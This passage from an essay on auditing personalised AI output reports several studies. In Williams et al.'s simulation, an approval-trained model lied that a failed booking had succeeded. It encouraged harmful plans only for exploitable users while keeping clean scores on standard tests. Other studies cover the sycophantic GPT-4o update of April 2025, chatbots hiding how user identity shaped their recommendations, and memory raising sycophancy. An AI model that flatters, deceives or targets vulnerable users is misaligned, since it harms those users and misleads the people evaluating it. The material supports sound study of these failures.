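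The first measure, the quality index, combines the ordinary scores for the six tasks, scaled so that the user's own profile scores 100. The second, the likelihood gain, shows how much a profile raises the model's probability for the user's real answer, compared with no profile. It is the difference in log probability per token (a word or part of a word), so a gain of 0.041 makes each token about 4% more probable on average.

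They then replaced the user's records in several ways:

| What the profile contained | Quality index | Likelihood gain per token |
|---|---|---|
| The user's own records | 100.0 | 0.041 |
| Another user's records, matched to the originals | 99.1 | 0.024 |
| The user's own records, with actions shuffled between situations | 98.7 | 0.018 |
| Another user's records, chosen at random | 98.5 | 0.012 |
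| Another user's whole profile | 98.0 | 0.005 |

The matched records came from other people who had faced similar situations. Liu and colleagues matched them on content, length, relevance to the request and, where possible, date, but not on what the person did. These records still gave 0.024 of the original gain of 0.041, or nearly 60%. If the only comparison had been with generic output, the whole gain would have seemed to come from knowledge of the user, when more than half of it came from having relevant examples of the task.

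Swapping the whole profile removes almost all of the gain, which makes the system look much more personal. But the swap changes the subject matter as well as the person. If Ruth reads about the sea and Owen reads about murders, his history is a poor guide to any ferry story, whatever endings he prefers. To isolate Ruth's taste, an auditor should use the profile of someone who also reads sea stories but, unlike her, prefers resolved endings.

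Quality falls only from 100.0 to 99.1, a much smaller drop than the one in likelihood gain. The quality index includes everything the model can do without knowing the user, such as summarising an article in a headline, so even a large change in personalisation barely moves it. An auditor who reports only overall quality could easily conclude that the profile makes no difference.

Liu and colleagues found three suitable matches for only 87.5% of the records and excluded the rest. People with unusual histories are probably the hardest to match, so the result may be least informative about those for whom a personal profile matters most. Liu and colleagues also describe the result as the effect of replacing records for one particular model, not as a causal claim about users.

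Another experiment in the paper shows why the comparison with generic output should look at individual cases as well as averages. Profiles of five retrieved records gave the best average quality among the fixed lengths the researchers tried, yet 23.2% of the outputs were worse than those the model produced with no profile. With ten records, 31.7% were worse.

They could call an output "worse" only because they also had the user's real answer to compare it with. A story service usually has no such answer, since nobody knows what story Ruth would have written.

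### Changing only the name

Eloundou and colleagues looked for unequal treatment by changing the user's name. They took about 1.1 million real opening messages to ChatGPT and sorted them into 66 tasks, such as writing a story or debugging code. Six OpenAI models answered the same messages with different names stored in the user's profile. To look for differences by gender, the researchers paired each message with two names typical of women and two typical of men.

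The researchers had another model, GPT-4o, judge whether giving one answer in each pair to a woman and the other to a man would represent a harmful stereotype, and if so, which answer would go to whom. At first they told GPT-4o which group had received each answer, and it labelled almost every difference as harmful. When they swapped the groups, it often labelled the same pair as harmful again. Hiding the groups reduced this problem, which is a good reason for human reviewers to work blind too.

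Random variation can also produce what looks like a stereotype. Suppose a model suggests education projects half the time and engineering projects half the time, whatever the user's name. In a quarter of pairs, the woman gets education and the man gets engineering. In another quarter, it is the other way round. Eloundou and colleagues therefore subtract the reverse rate from the forward rate:

net rate = P(harmful stereotype) − P(the same stereotype reversed)

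The net rate here is zero. The same subtraction works for the ferry stories. There is a 45% chance that only A's story is frightening and a 10% chance that only B's is, so the true gap is 35 points.

In a random sample of messages, the net rate of harmful gender stereotypes was below 0.1% for every model. The rate was highest for story writing, where GPT-3.5 Turbo, the oldest model in the study, exceeded 2%. The other models stayed below 1% on every task. Open-ended requests give a model the most freedom in what it writes, so a story service should expect higher rates than a service that answers factual questions. The researchers note that these biases could reinforce stereotypes across hundreds of millions of users even if no single user notices them.

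The researchers also used GPT-4o to search for differences that nobody had specified in advance. It compared small batches of answers, suggested features that seemed to differ, and checked each feature across thousands of pairs. The researchers kept the features that remained significant after a Bonferroni correction. They compared stories GPT-4o mini wrote for women's and men's names, where 50% would mean no difference between the groups. The version for a woman's name had more female pronouns for the main character in 52.7% of comparisons and more emotion in 52.1%. The version for a man's name had a slightly darker tone in 51.8%.

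These differences are small, and human readers might not notice them. To check GPT-4o's ratings, the researchers compared them with the average ratings of human judges. A correlation of 1 would mean that the two rose and fell exactly together. The correlation was 0.86 for harmful gender stereotypes, but 0.67 for stereotypes about Black users and only 0.34 for those about Hispanic users. For simple language, one of the features GPT-4o suggested, it was 0.48. The researchers call the list of features a proof of concept. An auditor could use a model this way to decide what people should read, but on this evidence shouldn't let it make the final judgment about racial stereotypes.

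ChatGPT can get a user's name from its memory or from custom instructions the user writes. Across tasks, GPT-4o mini's stereotype rates were about twice as high when the name came from memory as when it came from custom instructions. Outside researchers can imitate custom instructions through the API, but at the time of the study they could not fully reproduce memory, so their tests could have understated stereotyping.

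The study found no significant differences between groups in accuracy, clarity or other aspects of quality. That is reassuring, but GPT-4o rated these aspects on a common scale, so the finding doesn't show that women and men were equally happy with their stories. The study also changed only the name and kept the request the same, while real users from different groups may write differently and ask for different things. The researchers acknowledge that their method misses any bias this causes. They used only English messages, two genders and four racial groups.

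### Stereotype or taste

A woman who asks for a story may be glad to get one with a heroine. Eloundou and colleagues recognise an argument for tailoring answers to demographic groups in some contexts, because it might please more users on average. They also give the counterargument that a name is unreliable evidence of who somebody is. Comparing the responses that different names receive can't show which argument is right.

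One concern is stereotyped personalisation, which tailors output to assumptions about a group instead of to what the individual has shown they like. In *Stereotype or Personalization?*, Kantharuban, Milbauer and colleagues (2024) tested several popular chatbots for it, using four American racial groups. The chatbots gave racially stereotypical recommendations whether users stated their identity deliberately or revealed it only through indirect cues. When users asked about this, the chatbots' replies obscured the influence of identity. The researchers argue that chatbots should say openly when a user's identity has affected a recommendation. Until chatbots do so reliably, auditors need to compare outputs, because a chatbot's own account of why it recommended something is poor evidence.

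An auditor can partly separate stereotype from taste by varying both the name and the rest of the profile. Suppose the story service includes more weddings for women's names than for men's when a profile contains only a name. The auditor then adds the same 200 story ratings, none of them favouring weddings, to a profile with a woman's name and one with a man's, and repeats the test. If the gap disappears, the service was relying on the name only when it lacked better information. If the gap remains, the name is outweighing the subscriber's own ratings, which is much harder to defend as personalisation.

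Even if a gap between profiles eventually disappears, new subscribers get stereotyped results first and have to correct them through their ratings, which adds to the unequal effort that Cha describes.

### A counterfactual test for regulators

A regulator could turn the comparison of two profiles into an enforceable rule. *Regulating algorithmic filtering on social media* (Cen and Shah, 2020) proposes a way to do this for the algorithms that select posts for a feed. Each rule requires the algorithm to behave similarly under inputs x and x′ for every pair in a set S. An input is everything the platform uses to build a feed, including the user's past activity and contacts. For a rule that advertisements must not depend on sexual orientation, each pair would describe two users who differ only in sexual orientation.

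The users can be hypothetical. The auditor needs to submit inputs and see the resulting feeds, but doesn't need the platform's code or anyone's personal data. The test for one pair works as follows:

1. The auditor obtains a feed of m items for x and another for x′.
2. The auditor treats the items in each feed as independent draws from a probability distribution, and estimates the parameters of the two distributions, θ and θ′.
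3. The platform fails if (θ − θ′)ᵀ I (θ − θ′) ≥ (2/m) χ²ᵣ(1 − ε), with the estimates in place of the true parameters.

The left side measures the distance between the two feeds. I is the Fisher information, which measures how precisely the parameters can be estimated from the items, so a given difference counts for more when that precision is higher. On the right, r is the number of parameters, χ²ᵣ is a threshold from a standard statistical table, and ε is the highest false alarm rate the regulator will accept.

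With one yes-or-no feature, this is the earlier calculation in another form. For the ferry stories, the two estimates are 0.60 and 0.25, and the Fisher information at their midpoint is 1/(0.425 × 0.575), or about 4.1. The left side is therefore 0.35² × 4.1 ≈ 0.50. With 20 stories per profile and ε at 5%, the right side is (2/20) × 3.84 ≈ 0.38. The service fails because the left side is larger, just as a gap of 2.2 standard errors fails at the 5% level.

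Cen and Shah chose this test because they care about how feeds affect people's decisions, such as whether to get vaccinated. They prove that, under certain assumptions, if a platform passes and its feeds are long enough, its effect on a user's decisions is nearly the same whichever feed the user sees. They argue that this holds even for the most gullible user, who believes everything in the feed. The paper includes no experiments.

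It also predicts the useful side effect that a platform can pass more easily by showing people a mixture, because varied feeds are harder to tell apart. For example, under a rule that medical advice on COVID-19 must not depend on politics, left-leaning and right-leaning users would each see articles from both sides' outlets.

Repeated testing causes trouble here too. In the basic version, the platform fails the whole audit if it fails on any pair. With 50 independent pairs and ε at 5%, a platform that complied perfectly would fail 92% of the time. Cen and Shah also describe a version in which the regulator tolerates failure on a set share of the pairs, which would avoid this if the share were high enough. A platform can also wrongly pass if the auditor collects too few items to detect a real difference.

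Parts of this also apply to generated content. An auditor can create hypothetical subscribers for the story service and send requests without seeing the service's code. Twenty stories written for the same request can replace the 20 items in a feed. If the auditor restores the profile between requests, it is reasonable to treat the stories as independent.

The choice of features is more difficult. A platform that selects posts must already represent each one as a set of numbers to sort them, though an outside auditor may not have those numbers. A newly generated story has no such description, so the auditor has to choose what to measure. Two sets of stories could match in length, mood and endings even if the doctor was always a man in only one of them. Passing the test would therefore show only that the sets match on the features it measured.

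The guarantee about decisions carries over less well because it concerns someone who sees a long feed, while a subscriber sees only one of the 20 stories. In conversations, a different first answer may also change what the user writes next, so Eloundou and colleagues tested only the first message of each chat. *Mathematical Framework for Online Social Media Auditing* (2022) proposes monitoring how filtering affects what users learn, with real-time enforcement, but it too deals with content that a platform selects.

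A similarity rule must also allow personalisation. If S included Ruth and Owen, the service could comply only by making their stories alike, or by mixing enough brisk tales into Ruth's and quiet ones into Owen's that nobody could tell the two sets apart. Such variety may be healthy in medical news, but here it would mean sending both readers stories they dislike. A regulator could still use the test for narrow rules, such as a rule that changing a subscriber's name must not affect how often the stories end frighteningly.

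## Asking users to judge their own outputs

Comparing outputs can show that Ruth's profile changes the endings of her stories, but not whether she likes the change. Outsiders can answer narrower questions. For instance, Liu and colleagues had three annotators judge each of 200 examples in two tasks, partly on whether the output was consistent with the user's style. But as *Preference-Aware Rubric Learning for Personalized Evaluation* (2026) points out, outside annotators have to infer a user's preferences, so a tester has to ask Ruth herself.

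### A blind test with three stories

In a within-person test, each user judges every version, so the tester can't mistake a difference between users for a difference between versions. The invented story service could run one like this:

1. The tester takes a request that Ruth has really made, such as one for a story about a night ferry. The service writes it three times: with her profile, with no profile and with somebody else's. The model and the length limit stay the same, and the tester uses the first draft each time.
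2. A program shows Ruth two of the stories in random order, labelled only A and B, and then does the same with the other two pairs. Neither she nor the person running the session knows which story is which.
3. For each pair, Ruth says which story she would rather have received, or that they are about the same. She also says whether she would have been content with each one, because the better of two stories may still be bad.
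4. A few days later, she judges some of the pairs again without seeing her earlier answers.

Her choices between her own story and the generic one show whether she gains from personalisation. Whether her approval is a sound guide is a separate problem. Having her choose between her own story and the other person's tests whether the gain depends on the profile being hers. If the service had attached Owen's profile to her account, she would have no reason to prefer the story supposedly made for her, so this test can catch a mix-up that leaves every shared score unchanged.

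The third story, which Ruth reads, might include details about Owen's family or illness from his profile. The tester should use profiles whose owners have agreed to this, or remove the private details.

Blinding is also harder than in ordinary comparisons of models. *Chatbot Arena* (2024) describes a website where visitors put a question to two anonymous models, vote for the better answer, and only then learn the models' names. With personalised stories, Ruth can tell which one was meant for her if it includes her dog. The tester can ask her at the end to guess which stories were personalised for her. If she is nearly always right, she may have chosen some of them because she enjoyed being recognised.

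*RSI Arena* (2026) reports that people prefer longer and more heavily formatted answers, and adjusts its ratings of models for this. Users may likewise choose a personalised story only because the profile made it longer. But this adjustment isn't always right for personalised output, since some readers do want longer stories.

Salehi, Shafiei and colleagues (2024) ran parts of this test on images in *ViPer*. They asked 20 people to comment on 8 to 20 pictures and used the comments to personalise an image generator. Each person then ranked eight images made from the same prompt, one of which was personalised for them, so a random guess would put their own image first 12.5% of the time. People put their own first 86.1% of the time when the other seven were unpersonalised, and 65.4% of the time when the other seven were personalised for other people. The lower figure is more informative, because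 a single personalised image among seven unpersonalised ones may stand out just for being different.

Maerten, Verwiebe and colleagues (2026), in *Personalizing Text-to-Image Generation to Individual Taste*, included all three kinds of output. They trained a model to predict individual people's ratings of images and used it to improve prompts for six of those people, who then made 7,650 blind choices between images from 18 prompts. The published results imply that a person would choose an image made for them over the unoptimised original about 57% of the time, and over one made for another participant about 54% of the time. An image made for another participant would beat the original about 53% of the time, so nearly half of the apparent benefit of personalisation came from changes that also suited other people. Six people are too few to say how large the effect would be for most users.

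The results for text were less encouraging. In *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling* (2026), 87 people compared pairs of answers to their own past ChatGPT queries. One answer in each pair drew on memories about the participant, and the other did not. When the model was told to use memories where relevant, people preferred the answer with memories in 38.7% of comparisons and the one without in 41.9%, and called the rest about even. When it was told to use memories wherever possible, they preferred the answer with memories in 34.6% of comparisons and the one without in 49.3%.

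Models differed widely around this average. With the milder instructions, memories helped Claude Opus 5 (48.1% to 36.5%) and hurt Gemini 3.1 Pro (30.7% to 59.5%). The researchers chose pairs in which memory had made a substantial difference, so the figures don't describe typical queries. The study can't show whether Claude's gain came from knowing the user or just from having more material, because nobody saw an answer based on another person's memories.

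### Choices, marks and written criteria

The service could ask Ruth for a mark out of ten instead of a choice. She has to read only one story to give a mark, and it records how much she likes that story. But people use the scale differently.

Suppose Ruth marks harshly and would give 5 to a story made for her and 3 to a generic one. Owen marks generously and would give 9 to a story made for him and 7 to the generic one. Both would rate the personalised story two points higher. But if the service shows Ruth only her personalised story and Owen only the generic one, the personalised story scores 5 and the generic one 7, so personalisation seems to lower ratings by two points.

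If both readers mark both versions, the tester can instead average the differences between each reader's two marks, which cancels out how harshly each reader marks. A reader who uses the whole scale still counts for more than one who only gives marks from 6 to 8. Dividing each reader's differences by the spread of their marks corrects for this.

No adjustment to the marks can show whether a reader is harsh or is getting bad stories. If Ruth's average is 4 and Owen's is 8, she may be strict, or he may be getting better stories. Maerten and colleagues had 15 people mark each image in their dataset, so an analyst can see who gives lower marks to the same images. The story service's subscribers never read the same stories. Giving everyone a few shared stories to mark wouldn't solve this, because marks on the same story can differ for reasons unrelated to strictness, as they did when Ruth gave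 the shed story 8.55 and Owen gave it 3.55.

Small differences between marks are also unreliable. Maerten and colleagues trained a model that picked the image a person had marked higher about 66% of the time, and nearly 80% of the time when they excluded pairs with close marks. They conclude that much of the difference between close marks is random noise.

Choosing between two stories requires no scale, so harsh and generous readers count equally. But it takes twice as much reading, and the choice alone doesn't show how strong the preference is. *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling* compromised by letting people call an answer "much better" or "slightly better". Ten participants repeated 75 comparisons three days later and preferred the same answer in 68.0% of them. The figure was 73.9% where they had originally called one answer much better and 58.6% where they had called it slightly better.

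Even a clear choice is therefore only rough evidence of what someone prefers. If all the pairs were equally hard, people who chose their usual favourite 80% of the time would agree with their own earlier choices 68% of the time.

Users can also write down their own criteria, which, unlike a mark, explain their choice. Salehi and colleagues let people write as much or as little as they liked about each picture, then used a language model to turn the comments into liked and disliked attributes, such as muted colours or rough brushstrokes. But they note that users sometimes preferred details in other people's images that they had never mentioned in their own comments.

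Knowing the criteria also doesn't reveal how much each one matters. In *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling*, a language model predicted people's clear preferences correctly 58.1% of the time. Giving it a list of criteria, which another model had drawn up from participants' choices, raised this only to 59.6%. Learning the weight of each criterion from people's choices instead gave 72.8% accuracy. The two heaviest weights were for headings and length, which few people would think to list among the things they value. A tester should therefore rely mainly on choices, and use written criteria to find out what went wrong with a story that lost.

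### Turning choices into ratings

Suppose Ruth compares several versions of the story service over a few months, two at a time. To rank the versions for her, an analyst needs a way to combine choices between different pairs. The Bradley–Terry model gives each version a a positive strength βₐ and assumes that

P(a beats b) = βₐ / (βₐ + β_b)

If version a has three times the strength of version b, Ruth should choose version a 75% of the time. The analyst looks for the strengths that make her full set of actual choices most probable.

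Elo ratings, which come from chess, express the same idea on another scale and update it after every choice. If the versions have ratings Rₐ and R_b, the expected score of a is

Eₐ = 1 / (1 + 10^((R_b − Rₐ)/400))

After the choice, the new rating is

Rₐ + K(Sₐ − Eₐ)

where Sₐ is 1 for a win, 0.5 for a tie and 0 for a loss. K sets how far one result can move a rating, and is often 32.

Suppose Ruth's ratings are 1100 for the old version of the service and 1000 for the brisk one. The old version's expected score is 1/(1 + 10^(−0.25)), or 0.64. If she then chooses a brisk story, the old version loses 32 × 0.64 ≈ 20.5 points and falls to 1079.5, while the brisk version rises to 1020.5. If she chooses the old version, as expected, it gains only about 11.5 points and the brisk version loses the same amount. Maerten and colleagues published ratings of 1065 for a person's own images and 1038 for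 other people's, and the same formula gives a person's own images an expected score of 54%.

Elo ratings change after each vote, so the same votes in a different order can produce different ratings, as *GenAI Arena* (2024) notes. A Bradley–Terry fit uses all the votes at once, so their order doesn't matter. LMSYS's *Chatbot Arena* (2023) announced that the site was switching from Elo to Bradley–Terry, which gave it much more stable ratings.

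A Bradley–Terry fit can produce infinite estimates when votes are scarce. If Ruth compares two versions four times and chooses the same one each time, raising the winner's strength always improves the fit, so no finite estimate is best. Analysts often avoid this by penalising extreme strengths, as *From Uncertain Judgments to Calibrated Rankings* (2026) does. Elo avoids it because one vote can never move a rating by more than K points.

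Neither method describes real choices perfectly. In *Is Elo Rating Reliable?*, Tang, Wang and Jin (2025) tested eight sets of results, including chess games and Chatbot Arena votes, and rejected the Bradley–Terry assumptions for all of them. Elo still often predicted the next result better than more flexible systems did, mainly where each player had few games, and one user's votes are similarly sparse.

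### Whether 115 users disagree with the leaderboard

Gârbacea, Wang and Tan (2026), in *Personalized Benchmarking*, used both methods to rank language models separately for individual users. They studied 115 of the 13,383 users in a public set of Chatbot Arena votes, choosing those who had cast at least 25 votes each. They rated up to 20 models for each user from that user's votes alone, leaving out models the user had never judged. They measured how well each user's ranking correlated with the ranking from everyone's votes.

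The average correlation was 0.43 with Elo ratings and 0.04 with Bradley–Terry. Under Bradley–Terry, 57% of users had a correlation below 0.1. Gârbacea and colleagues conclude that a single leaderboard is "actively misleading" for choosing a model, and if they are right, an average would be almost useless to most individuals.

The users wrote their own questions, however, so some of the disagreement may come from differences in their tasks. A programmer and a poet could rank models differently even if they would agree on the quality of every answer.

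A bigger problem is that each user cast few votes relative to the number of models. Twenty models make 190 possible pairs, and the users asked an average of 59 different questions. With one vote per question, an average user could have compared at most 59 of the pairs, and each model would appear in only about six comparisons. For a user with 25 votes, it would appear in two or three. If every user would choose a certain model 64% of the time, it would still have a 37% chance of winning no more than three of its six comparisons with an average user. Individual rankings would therefore differ widely even if all 115 people had identical tastes.

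Statisticians describe this using reliability, the share of the variation in a set of measurements that reflects real differences and not chance. If r is the correlation that perfect measurements would show, the expected correlation between two imperfect ones is

observed correlation = r × √(reliability of one × reliability of the other)

The overall ranking uses so many votes that its reliability is close to 1. If an individual ranking has a reliability of 0.3, the expected correlation between the two is at most √0.3, or about 0.55, even for users who agree completely with the overall ranking. (Individual users can exceed this by luck or by casting more votes, and one reached 0.90.) The observed 0.43 would then correspond to a true correlation of 0.43/√0.3, or about 0.79, which would mean that users broadly agree but have some real differences.

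The value of 0.3 is an assumption, but a rough calculation suggests that it is reasonable. When two models are evenly matched, six comparisons give a rating with a standard error of about 140 Elo points. If the models' true ratings for a user have a standard deviation of 100 points, the reliability is 100²/(100² + 140²), or about 0.34. Uncertainty about the opponents' ratings would lower it further. The conclusion depends heavily on this number:

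| Assumed reliability of a user's ranking | Highest correlation to expect | True correlation implied by 0.43 |
|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | 0.45 | 0.97 |
| 0.3 | 0.55 | 0.79 |
| 0.5 | 0.71 | 0.61 |
| 0.8 | 0.89 | 0.48 |

Gârbacea and colleagues could estimate the reliability of each user's ranking of the models from the votes they already have, by splitting that user's votes randomly into two halves, ranking the models from each half, and correlating the two rankings. If the two rankings correlate at h, the reliability of the full ranking is about 2h/(1 + h), so a correlation of 0.18 would mean a reliability of about 0.3.

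The significance tests compare the correlations with zero, the value expected from random rankings, so they cannot show whether tastes differ. That would require a comparison with the correlations expected if tastes were identical. With 20 models, an individual's correlation must reach about 0.45 to be significant at the 5% level. If the expected correlation for a user who agrees with everyone else is at most 0.55, many such users would fall below 0.45 by chance.

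Gârbacea and colleagues interpret the gap between their two results as a sign that Bradley–Terry is more sensitive to individual preferences. They think Elo's gradual updates average these preferences away, and that the 0.43 probably reflects "smoothing toward the aggregate". But an individual's Elo ratings start at 1000 for every model and change only with that person's votes. Gradual updates therefore keep the ratings closer together, which doesn't favour the order other people prefer.

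Both results also come from the same votes, so if Elo shows a clear relationship between those votes and the overall ranking, the relationship exists and Bradley–Terry has failed to detect it. One likely reason is how Bradley–Terry handles models with very few votes. Without a penalty, it can rank a model that won its only comparison above one that won five out of six. Under Elo, starting from equal ratings, the first model gains 16 points and the second gains more than 50.

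It isn't obvious that this alone could reduce 0.43 to 0.04. Researchers could check by simulating votes for 115 users with identical tastes, giving each as many votes as a real user cast, and applying both methods to the simulated votes.

Some of the differences between users seem to be real. Gârbacea and colleagues tried to predict each user's ratings from the topics and style of their questions. For 18 users held out of the training data, their error was 35% lower under Elo and 12% lower under Bradley–Terry than if they had predicted the average ratings for everyone. But they also used those 18 users to choose the prediction models' design, so the figures are probably too favourable.

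The votes also date from 2023, which is old for language models. *Chatbot Arena* (Zheng, Sheng and colleagues, 2023) presented the site's first leaderboard that May, with Vicuna, a small open model, in first place. Differences in basic competence may have mattered more then. Taste could explain more of people's choices among today's leading models, but a study of 2023 votes can't show whether it does.

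### Why one vote from each person is not enough

Few platforms have many votes from each user. Aiyer and Shao (2026), in *How Many Repeated Pairwise Comparisons Are Needed for Ranking under Heterogeneity?*, note that Chatbot Arena's January 2024 data contained 240,000 votes from 90,000 users, an average of fewer than three each. They explain that one vote per person can give the wrong answer even about the average across users, however many people vote.

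Suppose 70% of the story service's subscribers mildly prefer its brisk version and would choose it 75% of the time, a gap of 191 Elo points. The other 30% strongly prefer the slow version and would choose it 98% of the time, a gap of 676 points. If everyone votes once, the brisk version wins with about 53% of the votes, yet the average gap favours the slow version by 69 points. Collecting more votes wouldn't reveal this, because the votes would look the same if every subscriber had a 53% chance of choosing the brisk version.

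Asking each person several times does reveal it, because some readers would choose the slow version nearly every time. Aiyer and Shao prove that the number of repeats needed grows only slowly as the average gap between versions shrinks. Their proof assumes that each answer is independent of the last, but Ruth may remember what she said. The service could write a new pair of stories each time. However, if a story takes ten minutes to read, ten pairs would take her more than three hours.

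### Borrowing evidence from similar users

When more votes are not available, an analyst can use partial pooling, which combines a user's own results with those of similar users. The less data the user has given, the more their estimate moves towards the others' average:

estimate = w × user's own result + (1 − w) × average of similar users, where w = n/(n + k)

Here n is the number of judgements the user has made. The constant k is the variance of the noise in one judgement divided by the variance of the real differences between similar users. If the users are nearly alike, k is large and the analyst relies mostly on the group.

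Suppose readers like Ruth choose their own story over the generic one 60% of the time, and k is 10. Ruth judges five pairs and chooses her own story every time. Her weight w is 5/15, so the estimate is 73%, not 100%. If she judges 40 pairs in total and chooses her own story in 90% of them, w rises to 0.8 and the estimate to 84%.

Partial pooling also works for Bradley–Terry strengths. It pulls a user's strengths towards those of similar users, whereas an ordinary penalty pulls them towards each other. *Moving Beyond Medical Exams* (2025) uses such a model for mental-health questions, with separate parameters for each annotator, to smooth the judgements while keeping important differences between annotators. For the 115 Arena users, a pooled model could also estimate directly how much of their disagreement was real.

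An analyst must first decide who counts as similar. *Clustering and Inference From Pairwise Comparisons* (2015) groups users by their choices and assumes that everyone in a group has the same Bradley–Terry strengths. It shows that a few comparisons from each person can then be enough to estimate most users' preferences. *Prompt-to-Leaderboard* (2025) uses prompts instead, and can rank models for one user from their chat history. But if Ruth and Owen both ask for stories about night ferries, a ranking based only on their prompts will be the same for both. Grouping people by age or sex would be worse, because it would build stereotypes into a test meant to detect them.

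Partial pooling usually makes estimates more accurate on average, but its estimates are least accurate for unusual users. Suppose a subscriber in Ruth's group prefers her own story to the generic one only 20% of the time. If she judges five pairs and chooses her own story once, her estimate is about 47%. The service would conclude that she had almost no preference, when her profile was making most of her stories worse. The estimate for a subscriber whose true figure was 60% would have no such error on average.

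The unusual subscriber can correct this by judging more pairs. After 40 pairs, her estimate would fall to about 28%, which is still too high. The extra judging adds to the unequal burden that Cha describes.

Pooling can also distort estimates of the benefit of personalisation, which depends on the group that gains least. If the analyst pools a small group with everyone else, its members' losses will look smaller than they are. The service can use pooled estimates to decide what to send each reader, but it should work out each group's gain from its own members' choices.

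## Checking whether users' approval can be trusted

A reader's choices show what she likes, but a service that learns from them can also raise its score by changing or flattering her. This could happen in three ways in the invented story service.

The service starts ending Owen's stories on cliffhangers. He rates each one 9 at midnight, but a month later he wishes he had slept. Ruth's profile shows that she has quarrelled with her sister, so the service writes her a heroine whose sister is wrong about everything, and Ruth rates the story 10. Brisk stories are also easier for the service to write than undecided ones, so it sends Ruth slightly more of them each month, until she stops missing the old kind.

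All of this approval is sincere, and a blind test on the day would confirm it. Owen will report his regret if someone asks him later. But Ruth may never regret the flattering story, and once her taste has shifted, her later verdict will reflect the new taste.

### The GPT-4o update of April 2025

The best-known case of misleading approval is an update to GPT-4o, one of the models in ChatGPT. OpenAI released the update on 24 and 25 April 2025 and began withdrawing it on 28 April. The updated model was noticeably more sycophantic, meaning it flattered users or agreed with them when it shouldn't have. It also validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged impulsive actions. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) explains how the update passed the company's tests.

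During training, the model writes responses, several reward signals score them, and OpenAI adjusts the model towards the responses that score higher. The update added a signal based on the thumbs-up and thumbs-down buttons in ChatGPT. OpenAI believes that this and other changes, each of which had looked beneficial alone, together weakened the main reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy.

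Some invented numbers show how this can happen. Suppose the main signal gives an honest reply 0.8 and a flattering one 0.6, while users' thumbs ratings give them 0.5 and 0.9. If the thumbs ratings count for 40% of the total, the honest reply scores 0.68 and the flattering one 0.72, so adding the ratings makes training favour the flattering reply.

OpenAI's offline tests of the new model generally looked good. Users also seemed to like the model in an A/B test, which gives the new version to a small number of users and compares the results. Some expert testers said the model felt slightly off, but they were more concerned about its tone and style, and the hands-on testing did not explicitly flag sycophancy. No release test measured sycophancy either. OpenAI gave more weight to the favourable offline and A/B results than to the unease of a few testers.

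The update also changed how the model used memory. OpenAI had seen cases in which memory made sycophancy worse, but had no evidence that it did so broadly.

After two days of monitoring, OpenAI decided that the model wasn't behaving as it should. It changed the model's standing instructions late on Sunday 27 April and started a full rollback the next day. User feedback was among the signals it had been monitoring, so users' verdicts had some value. The mistake was to rely on aggregate results from a small test. OpenAI admitted a related error in its first statement, saying it had "focused too much on short-term feedback", according to the forum post *Sycophancy in GPT-4o* (2025), which reproduces part of the statement.

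Within a week of the rollback, OpenAI said it was adding sycophancy tests to its release process. It also promised to treat problems with personality, reliability, deception and hallucination as reasons to block a launch, even when A/B tests look good. It further promised to give more weight to hands-on testing, let some volunteers try models before release, and publish known limitations with each update. To check these promises, an auditor would need to see whether a tester's unease has since delayed a release.

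### Harm aimed at a few users

*On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback* (Williams, Carroll and colleagues, 2024) studied the same kind of training in simulation five months before the GPT-4o update. The researchers repeatedly trained a small model, Llama-3-8B-Instruct, towards responses that simulated users approved of and away from those they disapproved of. In one setting, where the user could not see that the ticket-booking tool had failed, the model learned to say that the booking had succeeded.

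One experiment used a therapy-like setting in which only 2% of users were "gameable", meaning that they would reward the model for encouraging things like drug use or theft. The model learned to recognise these users from their background information. It encouraged their harmful plans and gave everyone else appropriate advice.

The model's scores on standard tests of sycophancy and toxicity did not change. Mixing safety examples into the training data improved the test scores but barely reduced the harm, even when those examples made up 75% of the data. The researchers also had another model veto harmful conversations before training. This stopped the lies about bookings, but the trained model began talking users out of booking.

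The experiment used only simulated users, whose vulnerability the researchers had built in. It therefore shows that training on approval can produce targeted harm if a few users reward it, but not how often this happens in practice.

An average can hide such harm, just as it can hide unfairness between users. If 98% of users gain 0.10 and 2% lose 1.00, the mean still rises:

0.98 × 0.10 − 0.02 × 1.00 = 0.078

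In the invented service, that 2% would be 100,000 people, and each could lose almost 4.9 before the mean fell to zero. Reporting each group separately would reveal the loss, but only if the people who lose report it. The vulnerable users in the experiment gave a thumbs-up, so a breakdown of approval by group would count them as having benefited. Calculating the benefit of personalisation from approval alone has the same weakness.

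In *Who's in Charge?*, Sharma, McCain and colleagues (2026) later used an automated tool to classify 1.5 million real conversations with Anthropic's Claude. They looked for conversations that could give users false beliefs, lead them to hand over moral judgements, or lead them to act against their own values. The most common severe risk was that of false beliefs, found in fewer than one in 1,000 conversations.

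They also examined conversations on which users had left feedback. Those with moderate or severe potential for harm received a thumbs-up more often than the average conversation. Some users who had sent messages drafted by Claude later regretted it, saying things like "it wasn't me". People who leave feedback may not be typical users, and the researchers mostly measured potential harm, since a transcript rarely shows what a user did next. Even so, high approval is no reason to skip a conversation when looking for harm.

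### What memory and profiles add

Agreement is often correct in a personalised system. If Ruth says she likes undecided endings, the service should accept that. *From Preference Data to Personalization* (Bhattacharjee, Sheynin and colleagues, 2026) therefore counts only inappropriate agreement, where a model fails to challenge a claim that warrants correction.

The Meta researchers wrote 3,298 messages, each designed to draw such agreement from a model talking to a particular imaginary person. They sent the messages to 14 models with that person's profile, with somebody else's, or with none. Adding the matching profile raised the rate of inappropriate agreement by 6.97 percentage points, while somebody else's profile made little difference. The rate rose for every model, by as little as 0.3 points for Claude 4.6 Opus and as much as 21.4 for GPT-4o Mini. When a long conversation about science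 and coding separated the profile from the message, the increase was only 3.87 points.

For *Interaction Context Often Increases Sycophancy in LLMs*, Jain, Park and colleagues (2025) had 38 students put their ordinary questions to a chatbot for two weeks. The students asked an average of 90 questions each. The researchers condensed each student's conversations into a memory profile, then gave five models descriptions of personal conflicts that ended with a question like "Was I wrong?" The conflicts came from an online forum whose members had judged the person asking to be in the wrong. The researchers counted a response as sycophantic if it didn't even suggest that the person was in the wrong.

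| Model | Sycophantic responses with no context | Estimated change with a memory profile |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 30% | +45 points |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 36% | +33 points |
| GPT 4.1 Mini | 73% | +16 points |
| Llama 4 Scout | 61% | No significant change |
| GPT 5.1 | 41% | No significant change |

Memory can therefore make sycophancy much worse, but doesn't always. The prompt that supplied the profile also told the model to personalise its response, and Jain and colleagues suspect this instruction mattered more than the facts about the student. Conversations unrelated to the student also increased agreement by up to 15 points in three of the models.

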